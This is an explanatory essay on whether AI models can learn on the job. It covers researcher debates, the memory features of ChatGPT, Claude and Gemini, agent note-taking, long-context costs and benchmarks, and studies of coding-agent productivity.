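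Karpathy said that people build up something like a context window during the day and then distil part of it into the brain during sleep, and that language models have no such phase. He imagined a model that would review what had happened, write its own training examples about it and train on them, perhaps by changing a small set of weights for each user. Patel asked whether this ability might emerge if developers rewarded models for remembering across many sessions, like the outer loop Amodei had described. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because a model starts from scratch whenever its context is empty.

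One obstacle to his proposal is that models write examples with too little variety. ChatGPT, he said, has only about three jokes. Each example looks fine by itself, but a model gets worse if it trains on too many of its own. He considered this an open research problem and thought it might be possible to encourage more variety. Sutton and Javed, by contrast, call synthetic data "a big mistake" because they believe no simulator can match the complexity of the world.

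Karpathy also wanted models to memorise less of their training text. They can recite a random string after one or two rounds of training on it, which no person could do, and he suspected that this memorised text distracts them from general patterns. He would prefer a small "cognitive core" that can think but looks up most facts. Continual learning would then have to be selective about what it added to the weights, or the core would fill up with memorised text again.

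In the interview, Karpathy explained why reinforcement learning is a poor way to learn. If three of a hundred attempts at a problem reach the right answer, training reinforces every step in those three, including the mistakes. A person would instead review which parts had gone well. Karpathy had seen papers that tried to add such a review, and he expected a major update to reinforcement learning algorithms. He said, "I think we need three or four or five more, something like that." People have often misreported this remark. Transformer, for example, wrote that he had said the field was just "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning.

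Karpathy was counting major updates to the algorithms, not papers, and he did not say they would solve continual learning. The confusion is understandable because reviewing one's work is also part of the sleep-like process he wanted. But the shortened version makes him sound far more optimistic than he was.

### Three more researchers, a year later

Patel returned to the question in September 2026 with three researchers from smaller companies. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he asked them for the most likely technical reason superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036.

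Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, said AI might keep mastering any task people turn into a benchmark without the ability carrying over to real work. If that happened, his default explanation would be that generalising the ability to learn had proved extremely hard and nobody had solved continual learning. He thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produced some of the necessary generalisation.

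John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Millidge's scenario. He added that models are held back by their weakest abilities, such as judgment and checking their own work. He said people greet each new model as AGI, but after about a month it starts to feel dumb. Schulman did not attribute this to a lack of learning, though new employees usually make the opposite impression because they improve during their first month.

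Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, asked how far current methods are from the best learner that could run on a chip. If the gap is large, a million automated researchers might refine current methods without finding much better ones. Sutskever and Sutton both think a better way to learn exists, but neither has shown how much better it would be.

The episode also included an advertisement for Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's xAI. In it, Patel said his team used the agent to pick out clips and to suggest edits based on a file of his preferences. An advertisement is poor evidence that the agent does these jobs well, but they are close to the ones he had used in 2025 to show what models couldn't learn. Vinyals would have recommended keeping such preferences in a file.

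### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

AI systems proved several long-open mathematical conjectures in 2026, some of them in a form that lets a computer check every step.

Such results count most against Karpathy's claim that models were bad at writing code nobody had written before and at going beyond what exists on the internet. His main example was nanochat, a small chatbot project in which models kept trying to replace his unusual routine for coordinating eight processors with the standard one. A proof of an open conjecture goes well beyond existing text, so either this weakness was less general than he thought or it has shrunk a great deal.

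The results also count somewhat against Sutskever's comparison with the over-practised student. Nobody can drill a model on the solution to an unsolved problem, so its training on solved ones must have carried over quite far. But the results don't show that models learn from as few examples as people do, or that skill in mathematics carries over to other work. Sutskever had also expected models to keep improving.

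Sutton had already told Patel in 2025 that "the math problems are different", because a system can compute the consequences of assumptions but has to learn what happens in the physical world. The new proofs don't contradict that claim. They are harder to reconcile with his June 2026 argument, reported in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, that generative AI can't evaluate its own outputs and is therefore incapable of real discovery.

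He could reply that the proof checker did the evaluating. The claim would then still hold for a language model working alone, but he would be conceding that a language model and a checker can make real discoveries together without a new way of learning. That concession matters less outside mathematics, because most jobs, including those of Patel's video editors, have nothing as strict as a proof checker.

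A proof is also weak evidence that a system can learn on the job, because the proof would still be correct if the system forgot everything it learned while finding it. A more informative test would be whether proving one theorem makes it easier for the system to prove another in the same field, without retraining by its developer.

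## What the labs' memory features do

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini already have memory features that carry information from one conversation to the next without retraining. The companies document these features in enough detail that a reader can trace what happens to a single remark.

### From a remark to a later reply

Suppose a podcaster asks a chatbot to mark up an interview for editing and tells it to cut the long pauses. A week later she brings another episode to a new conversation and hopes she won't have to repeat the instruction.

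The software first has to identify the remark as worth keeping. The podcaster might dislike pauses in general or mean only this episode, and her words don't make clear which. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's original memory relied on strong cues such as "remember", so it could easily have missed this remark. Newer versions pick up more from ordinary conversation, so they have more chances to turn a one-off instruction into a rule.

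Next, a model writes a note, perhaps "Prefers tight edits" or "Wants long pauses cut". The first is too vague to act on, and both leave out her reason, which may have been that this guest had a bad connection. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains why good notes are hard to write. The model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy of itself would not, guess how that copy will react to the note, and keep the note as short as possible.

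The software then stores the note outside the model, where it can go stale. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a takeaway that is still open. Using the old memory, the assistant suggests all-night places in Singapore, although the user is back in California. OpenAI's newer system is meant to change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip ends. The system can make that correction from the date alone, but it can learn that the podcaster has come to like pauses only from something she says or does.

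When she starts the new conversation, the software selects which notes to use. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT looks for personal context when it is likely to improve the reply, rather than searching the user's history every time. A request to "get episode 41 ready" doesn't mention pauses, so a search might return notes about earlier guests and miss the one about pauses. If she made the original remark inside a project with its own separate memory, the software won't look there.

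Finally, the software puts the selected notes into the context window with her request. Learn Prompting's *OpenAI's Memory Improvements for ChatGPT* compares this to starting with a few bullet points on the page instead of a blank page. The model can still misapply what it reads. The LessWrong essay reports that Kimi K2.5 always mentioned an irrelevant note about apples, while Claude ignored it. A model could similarly misapply the podcaster's note by cutting the silence after a guest describes a death in the family.

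None of these steps changes the weights. A model with weights *W* gives each possible reply *y* to a message *x* a probability, *P*<sub>*W*</sub>(*y* | *x*). A memory feature adds a note *m* to the input, so the probability becomes *P*<sub>*W*</sub>(*y* | *m*, *x*). Training on the podcaster's feedback would instead change *W*. If she deletes the note and the software can't find another copy of her remark, the model treats her as it did before she made the remark.

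Anthropic also lets users export Claude's memory and import memories from other companies' assistants, an experimental option described in Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. This works because the memory is text that any model can read, whereas a change to Claude's weights would be useless to a model with different weights.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

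OpenAI started testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT users on 13 February 2024 (*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, 2024). It launched the feature in April and had extended it to free accounts by September. At this stage the memory was a list of separate facts, such as that the user owned a coffee shop or had a toddler who loved jellyfish.

On 10 April 2025, ChatGPT also began to draw on all of a user's past chats. Willison (2025) noted in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* that only paying users had this at first. Free users got a lighter version in June, with short-term continuity between conversations.

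OpenAI calls the method behind the April change "dreaming". A background process goes through the chat history and revises what ChatGPT has on record about the user. For a year this process supplemented the list of saved memories, because it was not good enough to replace the list. The version OpenAI released on 4 June 2026 can work without the list. OpenAI said at the time that saved memories had often gone stale and could contradict one another, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT’s memory works*. OpenAI had also cut the computing power needed to serve free users to about a fifth of what it had been.

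The name recalls Hassabis's comparison with sleep. Like memory consolidation, the process reviews recent experience and keeps a small part of it, but it produces better notes without changing the model's own knowledge.

The first version of Claude's feature did much less. From August 2025, Claude could search past chats when a user asked it to. In BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*, an Anthropic spokesperson stressed that this was not persistent memory and did not build a profile of the user. Willison found that Claude used two tools, one to search conversations and one to list recent ones. He liked that each use appeared on the screen, so users could see when Claude was consulting old chats.

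Automatic memory followed for Team and Enterprise customers on 11 September (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It condensed a user's chats into a summary that was updated every 24 hours. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced the summary for most users with short files on separate topics, which Claude writes during the conversation. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, a deadline moves to September and Claude takes the change into account in the next conversation. Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office tasks, uses the same files when it runs in the cloud. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) dates that change to 25 August.

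OpenAI and Anthropic have moved in opposite directions. ChatGPT went from notes written during a chat to a summary revised in the background, and Claude went from a daily summary to notes written during the chat. Notes written during a chat are available sooner, while a later review can compare many conversations and find contradictions between them. OpenAI compared ChatGPT's memory systems from 2024, 2025 and 2026, and reported that the newest was better at recalling facts about the user, following preferences and accounting for the passage of time. The tests covered only ChatGPT, and the three systems may have differed in more than the timing of their notes.

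Subscribers could already ask Google's Gemini to refer to past chats, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Temporary Chat’ and ‘personal context’* (2025). On 13 August 2025 Google began to make this automatic and turned it on by default, starting with the 2.5 Pro model in some countries. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* gives the example of a user who has discussed a comic book and later asks for a birthday party theme, where Gemini might suggest one based on the user's favourite character. Users can also type in facts for Gemini to keep, such as that they don't own a car. Google released Personal Intelligence, the feature that Hassabis called "baby steps", in January 2026.

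| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | Test in February 2024, launch in April 2024 | Search on request in August 2025 | Past chats on request, for subscribers, before August 2025 |
| Automatic use of past chats | April 2025, paid accounts first | September 2025, business plans first | August 2025, in some countries first |
| Separation by project | Optional | Each project has its own memory | Not described in Google's announcement or help page |
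| User control | Correct or delete notes, turn memory off, use temporary chats | Edit or delete each topic, pause or reset memory, use incognito chats | Edit or delete saved facts, turn memory off, use temporary chats |
| Late 2026 | Summary revised in the background | Short topic files written during chats | Saved facts, past chats and Personal Intelligence |

These controls remove less than they appear to. In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" makes the information come up less often but doesn't delete its source. To remove a saved memory fully, a user has to delete the memory, the chat it came from, and any copies in files or connected apps. Claude's topic files also remain after the user deletes the conversation they came from, whereas the old daily summary dropped anything from a deleted chat.

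Even finding the note responsible for a bad reply can be difficult. ChatGPT lists sources under some of its answers, but OpenAI says the list may omit things that shaped the reply. Gemini sometimes labels a reply as using saved information when it didn't, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. A podcaster whose dramatic pauses keep disappearing may not know which of several stored remarks to correct.

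### The notes that agents keep

Chatbot memory is mostly about the user. An agent that works on a long job also needs to remember the work, including what it has tried, what failed and where things are.

Programmers commonly give coding agents a short file of instructions to read at the start of every session. *When Memories Get Good* describes one that its author keeps for Claude, which points to much longer documentation that the agent can search when necessary. The essay proposes that agents write both kinds of text themselves. After each job, the agent would add a few short notes that always stay in the context window, such as "This company prefers me to communicate in German", and save to disk a detailed account of what it did and learned.

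The short notes would eventually fill the window. The essay uses made-up numbers to show how much room there is, assuming a window of a million tokens with half reserved for the current job. An agent that does ten jobs a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each, an amount the author considers very high, would fill the other half in 50 days. At 1,000 tokens a day, it would take 500 days. By then the developer would probably have released a better model, which could inherit the notes and shorten them.

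The calculation assumes that the agent can use half a million tokens of notes as well as it uses a page. Anthropic's advice for Claude Tag, an agent that works in the messaging service Slack, suggests that notes become a problem at a much shorter length. Anthropic describes the agent's memory as "a curated note, not a transcript" and advises users to keep saved instructions short because long ones crowd out everything else.

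Claude Tag's memory belongs to the channel where people talk to it. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* explains that public channels share their notes across a company's workspace, while each private channel keeps its own. This is a modest version of Patel's idea that copies of a model could pool what they learn. Anyone in a channel can change the notes, which creates a problem that personal memory doesn't have. If one editor wants the long pauses cut and another wants them kept, the agent may follow whoever spoke last.

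Skill files, another kind of agent memory, each contain instructions for one kind of task, such as preparing an interview for release, and sometimes programs to run. The agent usually loads only a brief description of each skill until a task requires the rest, so a company can keep many of them without filling the context window. A skill can become outdated even if the task never changes, because a new model may be capable of a better method. Brockman saw this at OpenAI, where some of the staff's skill files made Astra's work worse.

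Agents also write summaries when the context window fills up mid-job, which developers call compaction. The LessWrong essay describes this as the same task as writing memories, since in both cases a model compresses what it knows for a successor that will see only the result. The losses add up with repetition, so a detail with a 90 percent chance of surviving each summary has only a 59 percent chance of surviving five. An agent that can search its original text, as Astra can in Codex, may recover what the summaries dropped.

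The essay also sketches a way to train models to write better notes. A model would do a task and write notes on it. Fresh copies would then attempt other tasks with those notes in their context, and the reward would be their combined score minus a penalty for the notes' length. Most of the tasks would resemble the first, but about a tenth would be unrelated, to teach the model when to ignore a note.

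Suppose the note "cut all pauses" raises the scores on nine interviews by 2 points each but lowers the score on a radio play by 3, and the length penalty is 1 point. The note earns 18 − 3 − 1 = 14. The longer note "cut pauses in interviews" might have a penalty of 2 but not affect the play, so it would earn 16. Training would therefore favour the longer note, because it limits the cuts to interviews. This training resembles the outer loop Amodei described in 2025, because the weights change only while the model practises in the laboratory. The author had not tested the idea.

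### Altman's whole life in a context window

At an event held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital in May 2025, someone asked Altman whether customising models with extra training was a stopgap. He said the "platonic ideal" was "a very tiny reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context" (Sequoia Capital, *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, 2025). The context would include every conversation, book and email from a user's life, plus everything they had ever looked at, and it would grow as they had new experiences. "The model never retrains, the weights never customize", he said. He admitted that this was not yet possible, but he considered everything else a compromise.

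A trillion tokens is about enough to hold one person's life. At the rate Hassabis gave for live video, a million tokens for 20 minutes, it would cover about 57 years of 16-hour days. But with the 100 kilobytes of stored results per token assumed earlier for a long conversation, that life would take up 100 petabytes, slightly more than the 95 petabytes needed to give every Gemini user a small set of personal weights. Altman's ideal therefore depends on a way to handle context with far fewer computing resources, and he said only that the model would have to reason over all of it efficiently.

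The answer also helps to interpret his remark three months later that GPT-5 lacked continuous learning. His ideal assistant never changes its weights, so he probably wasn't insisting that a model learn by changing them. He may still have meant different things on the two occasions, since the question in May was about fitting a model to one customer, while the remark in August was about what general intelligence requires.

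Later in August 2025 Altman told reporters that GPT-6 would adapt to its users and let them create chatbots that mirrored their tastes, according to Newsio's *Sam Altman on GPT-6* (2025). "People want memory", he said. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shifts focus to GPT-6* reported that he expected memory to be the big breakthrough, with the model recalling users' preferences, habits, ideologies and tone of voice. Adapting a model to its user in this way is a narrower aim than building one that gets better at a job.

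In December he said that AI memory was still in its "GPT-2 era", a remark that The Daily AI Show's *AI Memory Is Still in Its GPT 2 Era* (2025) discussed at length. GPT-2 came out more than three years before ChatGPT, so he was presenting memory as an early technology with large gains to come. OpenAI's next big change to ChatGPT's memory was a product update in June 2026, three months before GPT-6 Astra. At Astra's launch, OpenAI emphasised the model's notes for long programming jobs.

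Memory matters for a commercial reason unrelated to AGI. Kantrowitz (2025), in *I Spoke With Sam Altman*, called it OpenAI's "real moat", because people who have built up a history with one assistant will be reluctant to start again with another. Anthropic's import tool is an obvious response from a competitor with fewer users.

### The products beside the positions

OpenAI's products fit Brockman's view that it doesn't matter whether memory is in the weights. They are further from Altman's ideal, since ChatGPT's memory deliberately doesn't retain every detail. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* advises users to save anything they want ChatGPT to always remember.

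Amodei named longer context as a route to continual learning, but Claude's memory consists of short files and searches. For now, it looks more like the file system that Vinyals of Google DeepMind recommended than like a context window of 100 million words. Anthropic may be waiting for long contexts to become cheaper and more reliable.

Google has the widest gap between its product and its leader's stated goal. Hassabis wanted a technique that changes the model itself, and he was open about the gap.

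None of the three companies calls memory continual learning in its announcements or help pages for these features, although Patel had predicted that the labs would release something under that name in 2026. They do describe memory in terms of learning. OpenAI writes that it helps ChatGPT "learn your preferences, projects, and constraints", Google that Gemini can "learn from your past conversations over time", and Anthropic that Claude "builds understanding over time". That is fair in the everyday sense that the podcaster's assistant has learned what she likes. Memory would also count as continual learning for anyone who, like Brockman, judges the whole system and not just the model.

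## Whether long context and notes can replace learning on the job

After six months in a job, most employees are much better at it than when they started. A model with frozen weights can match that improvement only if someone can record what the employee learned, the record fits in the context window or is easy to search, and the model uses it as well as the employee uses memory. Amodei thinks programming already comes close to meeting these conditions, but Patel doubts that many other jobs do.

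### Arguments that context is enough

Nathan Lambert, who called continual learning a nerd snipe, replied to Patel in August 2025. He thought the problem required better systems around the model, not a new way to learn. In his view, developers could give models far more of the information that employees have, and more computing time to work through it. The result would look like learning to the user, although the model's weights would stay the same.

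That prediction about scaling doesn't specify how much information would be enough. Mowshowitz was more specific after Amodei's February 2026 interview. He bet that Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, could do most of a video editor's tasks after six months, with some supervision, if someone gave it as much attention as a new editor gets and had it keep copious notes. He suspected that Patel had mostly not tried this, since until recently trying it would have been slow and expensive. He agreed that programmers have written down more of what they know than other workers, but thought that other workers could start doing the same.

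Mowshowitz also asked what would happen to a model's learning when its developer replaces the model every two months. An employer would use three models in six months, and only written notes would carry over from one to the next.

Mowshowitz's bet depends on an employer willing to spend six months coaching the model, whereas Patel had complained that he had no way to make a model better by working with it. The benefit could be large, though, because the employer could then copy the notes for as many assistants as he wanted.

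A more basic objection is that people know things they cannot put into words, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. An editor may cut away from a speaker half a second early because it feels right. A note that reads "cut a little earlier" records a fact about this skill, but a model can't use it to judge when to cut early.

But a record can contain the work itself as well as explanations. If an editor revises four passages of transcript a day, and the before and after versions of each total 2,000 tokens, six months of work yields 500 examples in a million tokens. Patel found that a model made good suggestions once he had rewritten several bad paragraphs, so models can pick up some taste from examples alone. It is much less clear that 500 examples would teach a model what an editor learns from producing them. The editor also sees how Patel reacts to each attempt, and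 the record would include those reactions only if somebody wrote them down.

### Six months of work in tokens

Suppose an employee takes in 30,000 tokens of messages, documents and conversation each working day. That is about 22,500 words, or an hour and a half of steady reading. Over 125 working days, it adds up to 3.75 million tokens, nearly four times the million-token window that several leading models had in 2026.

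This estimate covers only text. At the rate Hassabis gave for live video, 30,000 tokens would cover 36 seconds, so the estimate is far too low for a model that has to process the footage it edits.

At about four bytes per token, the text of the whole half-year takes up only 15 megabytes. The KV cache, the intermediate results that a server keeps so that the model can use the text, takes up far more space.

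For every token in the context, each layer of the network produces two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model writes a new token, it compares its current state with all the earlier keys. The better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value goes into the result. Consider a model with 80 layers and eight sets of keys and values in each layer, known as heads. Each key or value contains 128 numbers, and each number takes up two bytes. One token then needs

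2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. The larger Llama 3 model that Patel discussed with Karpathy has these dimensions, which is why he put its storage at about 320 kilobytes per token.

The cache for 3.75 million tokens takes up about 1.2 terabytes, some 80,000 times as much as the text. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the cache for one employee's half-year would fill nearly 16 of them and leave too little room for the model's weights. The model also has to read the whole cache for every token it writes, so a reply of 500 tokens would mean reading about 600 terabytes.

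Engineers can shrink the cache to about 300 gigabytes by storing each number in four bits instead of 16. If they also have only one layer in six attend to the whole text, and the others to just the most recent part, the cache falls to about 50 gigabytes, which fits on a single chip. But lower precision makes the matches between tokens less accurate, and most of the layers no longer have access to what happened in the first month.

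Summaries instead shorten the text before it reaches the model. If an agent reduces each day's 30,000 tokens to 1,000 tokens of notes, the half-year comes to 125,000 tokens, which take up 41 gigabytes of uncompressed cache. The notes may leave out something that later matters. The agent can keep the original 15 megabytes of text on disk and search it, but only if it suspects there is something to find.

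This arithmetic helps to explain why Amodei called longer context an engineering problem. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said developers have to "train at longer contexts and then learn to serve them at inference." Serving a long context means holding the cache in memory and reading it quickly enough. Nothing in the calculation requires a scientific discovery, so he seems right that serving is an engineering problem, although using 16 chips for one user would be very expensive.

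Training may be harder than he suggested. Patel pointed out that a lab training on longer texts can presumably fit fewer of them into the same computing budget. There is also some evidence that training on longer texts harms the model in other ways. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compared long-context and short-context versions of two families of open models, Phi-3 and OLMo 3, and found the long versions significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons. When the researchers trained models at a range of context lengths, performance started to fall beyond 8,000 tokens on language modelling and beyond 2,000 on two sets of shorter tests. Larger models showed the same pattern. These results suggest that a longer window has drawbacks even when memory isn't a constraint, though the leading labs may have found ways around them, since they have trained much larger models for far longer contexts.

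### How well models use what they read

The simplest test of long context is to hide one sentence in a long document and ask the model to find it. According to *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on understanding long texts, leading models do this almost perfectly. But in other tests, accuracy drops sharply beyond 100,000 tokens when the text only implies the important information. Models also fail on questions that require combining facts from different parts of a document.

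Much of what an editor learns is like this. Patel may never say that he dislikes long introductions, but an editor could work it out from a dozen small complaints over three months. A search for the word "introduction" might find none of those complaints.

A model's performance depends on the difficulty of the question as well as the length of the text. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on artificial tasks of 128,000 tokens. Several models did quite well on the easier versions, but performance "uniformly crashes" as the tasks get harder, even though the texts stay the same length. A company that tries out a long-context assistant with simple questions could therefore overestimate its abilities.

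*ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on texts from 8,000 to a million tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, most models lost roughly the same number of points each time the length doubled. Beyond that the models diverged sharply, so results at 128,000 tokens are a poor guide to results at a million. Models that reason before answering did better at every length and lost a smaller share of their performance as texts got longer. The 3.75 million tokens in the example are almost two doublings beyond the longest texts tested.

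A model's attention to a text is also uneven. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports tests of three models on texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, in which all three made the least use of evidence near the middle. If the same pattern held for a six-month record in date order, a model would make the least use of the third and fourth months. One of the three models, Jev, which chooses from a fixed set of answers, scored 93.5 percent on questions about texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5 percent on texts of around 20,000. The questions about the longer texts may also have been harder, so length may not explain the whole drop.

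None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra or the current Claude models, which may handle longer and harder texts. Reasoning models have improved steadily, which supports Amodei's view that the problem will shrink. Even so, a buyer who knows that a model's context window can hold six months of work still knows little about how much of that work the model will take into account.

### Whether agents improve with practice

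A direct test would give an agent a series of related jobs and check whether the later ones go better because of the earlier ones. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) does this in six fields, including software, sales forecasting and poker. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it needs fewer. The database has hidden quirks, such as prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers these quirks doesn't have to rediscover them. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

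A strong model might score well without learning anything. The researchers therefore ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every question. They measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in the context window was the best system in the study, and it achieved almost exactly that gain.

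| Model | Whole history in context | Model's own notepad | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | Claude Code 23.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | Mem0 20.2%, Codex 14.6%, ACE 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | Not tested | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | |

Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE keeps a playbook that it updates after each problem, and it cost more to run than any other system. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history beats systems built to manage memory. Their results support this only in part, since GPT-5.4 did as well with Mem0 as with the full history, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with a notepad than with the full history. The margins of error are also several points wide. But GPT-5.4 did clearly better with the full history than with a notepad, so a model's own notes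 can't be counted on to preserve what it learned.

The agents often kept an early mistaken belief even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. New employees do this too, but an agent that writes the mistake into its notes will read it again at the start of every job.

This benchmark's maximum score is a theoretical limit, not the score of an experienced person, so a 25 percent gain doesn't mean that models learn a quarter as well as people. The sequences contained only tens of problems, far fewer than an employee meets in six months. The researchers tested no method that changes a model's weights, so their results can't show whether one would do better.

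Experience made almost no difference to how well the best system worked in a codebase, a result that bears directly on Amodei's argument. He could reply that an agent that can reread the code each time has little left to learn. But the researchers designed every task so that experience should help, and had outside experts check this, so the agent may have failed to learn things that would have helped.

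*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to ordinary office work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each made up of five assignments in the same role. In one task, a chip engineer's agent lists the differences between an old processor design and the latest version, then uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapt a fix for the old design, prepare a security review and write a notice to customers. An agent has to pass each assignment before it can try the next. Its weights stay frozen, but it can keep notes and skills throughout. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of all assignments and completed 23.3 percent of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try after a failure.

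Strict marking explains much of what looks like poor learning in these scores. To pass a level, an agent must satisfy every one of about 27 criteria. If it had an independent 98 percent chance on each, it would pass 0.98²⁷, or 58 percent, of the levels it attempted. An agent that fails a level also loses all the levels above it. An agent that passed three quarters of the levels it reached, without getting better or worse, would complete 0.75⁵, or 24 percent, of the tasks and pass 46 percent of all levels, much like the best system. If the later assignments are harder, a steady pass rate could conceal some learning. We can't tell from these scores whether it does, because they don't include results for a copy of the agent with no memory of its earlier work.

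Notes can also do harm. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had agents repair code over 12 rounds and save useful instructions as they went. An instruction from one kind of repair could make the agent worse at another. An agent that kept a separate memory for each kind scored on average 0.055 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than an agent that never updated its memory, and 0.063 higher than an agent with a single shared memory. The agent with the shared memory therefore scored about 0.008 lower than the one that never updated its memory.

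Cheng and colleagues also ran tests on each instruction before the agent saved it, which is rarely possible outside programming.

Agents with frozen weights do improve under favourable conditions. *Use and Disuse* (2026) tested a memory system called Hippocam on sequences of up to 300 tasks. On a set of medical diagnosis problems, its accuracy kept rising after some early fluctuations, and two competing systems also improved. But after every attempt the agents were told whether they were right and given a reference answer, which is better feedback than most employees get. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) fairly says that present agents "cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments". They improve much less predictably when nobody tells them the answers or tests their notes.

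### The programming example at work

Amodei's best evidence was that coding agents did well without learning on the job. In reply, Patel cited a trial in which AI tools had slowed down experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the trial between February and June 2025, estimated the slowdown at 19 percent, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The researchers thought one likely cause was that the models lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. If so, reading the codebase had not given the models everything that an experienced contributor knew.

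That result is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had also taken part in the first trial, and their tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, though the interval runs from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the new recruits, the estimate was about 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

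METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they were unwilling to do without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI was most useful.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided this problem by giving everyone AI. Participants were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours to speed up a training program. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This supports Mowshowitz's point about replacing models, since a new release brought a large improvement without any model learning on the job. However, the task was self-contained and took one day, so nobody needed to know how a particular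 company did things.

In broader tests, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. But being good at research tasks is different from having spent six months learning what a particular client wants.

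Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own staff gives more evidence about real jobs. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary, describes the design. Engineers were committing code at 5.1 times the December 2025 rate. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that the adopters added considerably more code after adoption. Engineers deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code written by people. But adoption wasn't random, so some of the increase may have other causes.

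The result for reversed code supports Amodei. If the agents had lacked much of what an experienced engineer knows about the codebase, colleagues would probably have undone more of their work. But people were supervising the agents, and they probably supplied some of the knowledge the agents lacked. Interactive sessions were waiting for a person about 80 percent of the time, and the share of staff time spent managing agents rose from 10 to 22 percent.

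The change in hiring gives some support to both sides. Junior people fell from 27 to 9 percent of new technical hires. Managers now care less about technical expertise and more about judgment and the ability to work independently. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said in April that they had cut hiring because of AI. Technical expertise is largely written down, so models already have much of it. People usually develop judgment over years of work, which suggests Patel is right about at least part of the job.

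In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026) highlighted one engineer's complaint that agents can't tell which of their own requests are urgent. The engineer compared them to children who sound equally alarmed whether they want a juice box opened or are bleeding from a cut finger. Hochstein thinks the agents have a poor idea of what the people around them are trying to do. A colleague who had been there six months would usually know when to interrupt. A file of instructions might fix the most obvious cases, but it would need updating as priorities changed during the day.

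More of the work may also be shifting from writing to conversation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reported that the median Anthropic employee spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year ago. An agent learns nothing from a meeting unless someone gives it a recording or notes.

Outsiders have only a limited view of this. Anthropic gave METR's assessors unusually good access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

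Studies of other companies are less favourable to Amodei's view. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) examined 300 million work events at 718 firms and compared companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Reviewers may have been correcting violations of unwritten local habits. They may also have been struggling with larger or more numerous changes, which would have little to do with learning. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* similarly reports that developers using AI write much more code without a matching increase in new software.

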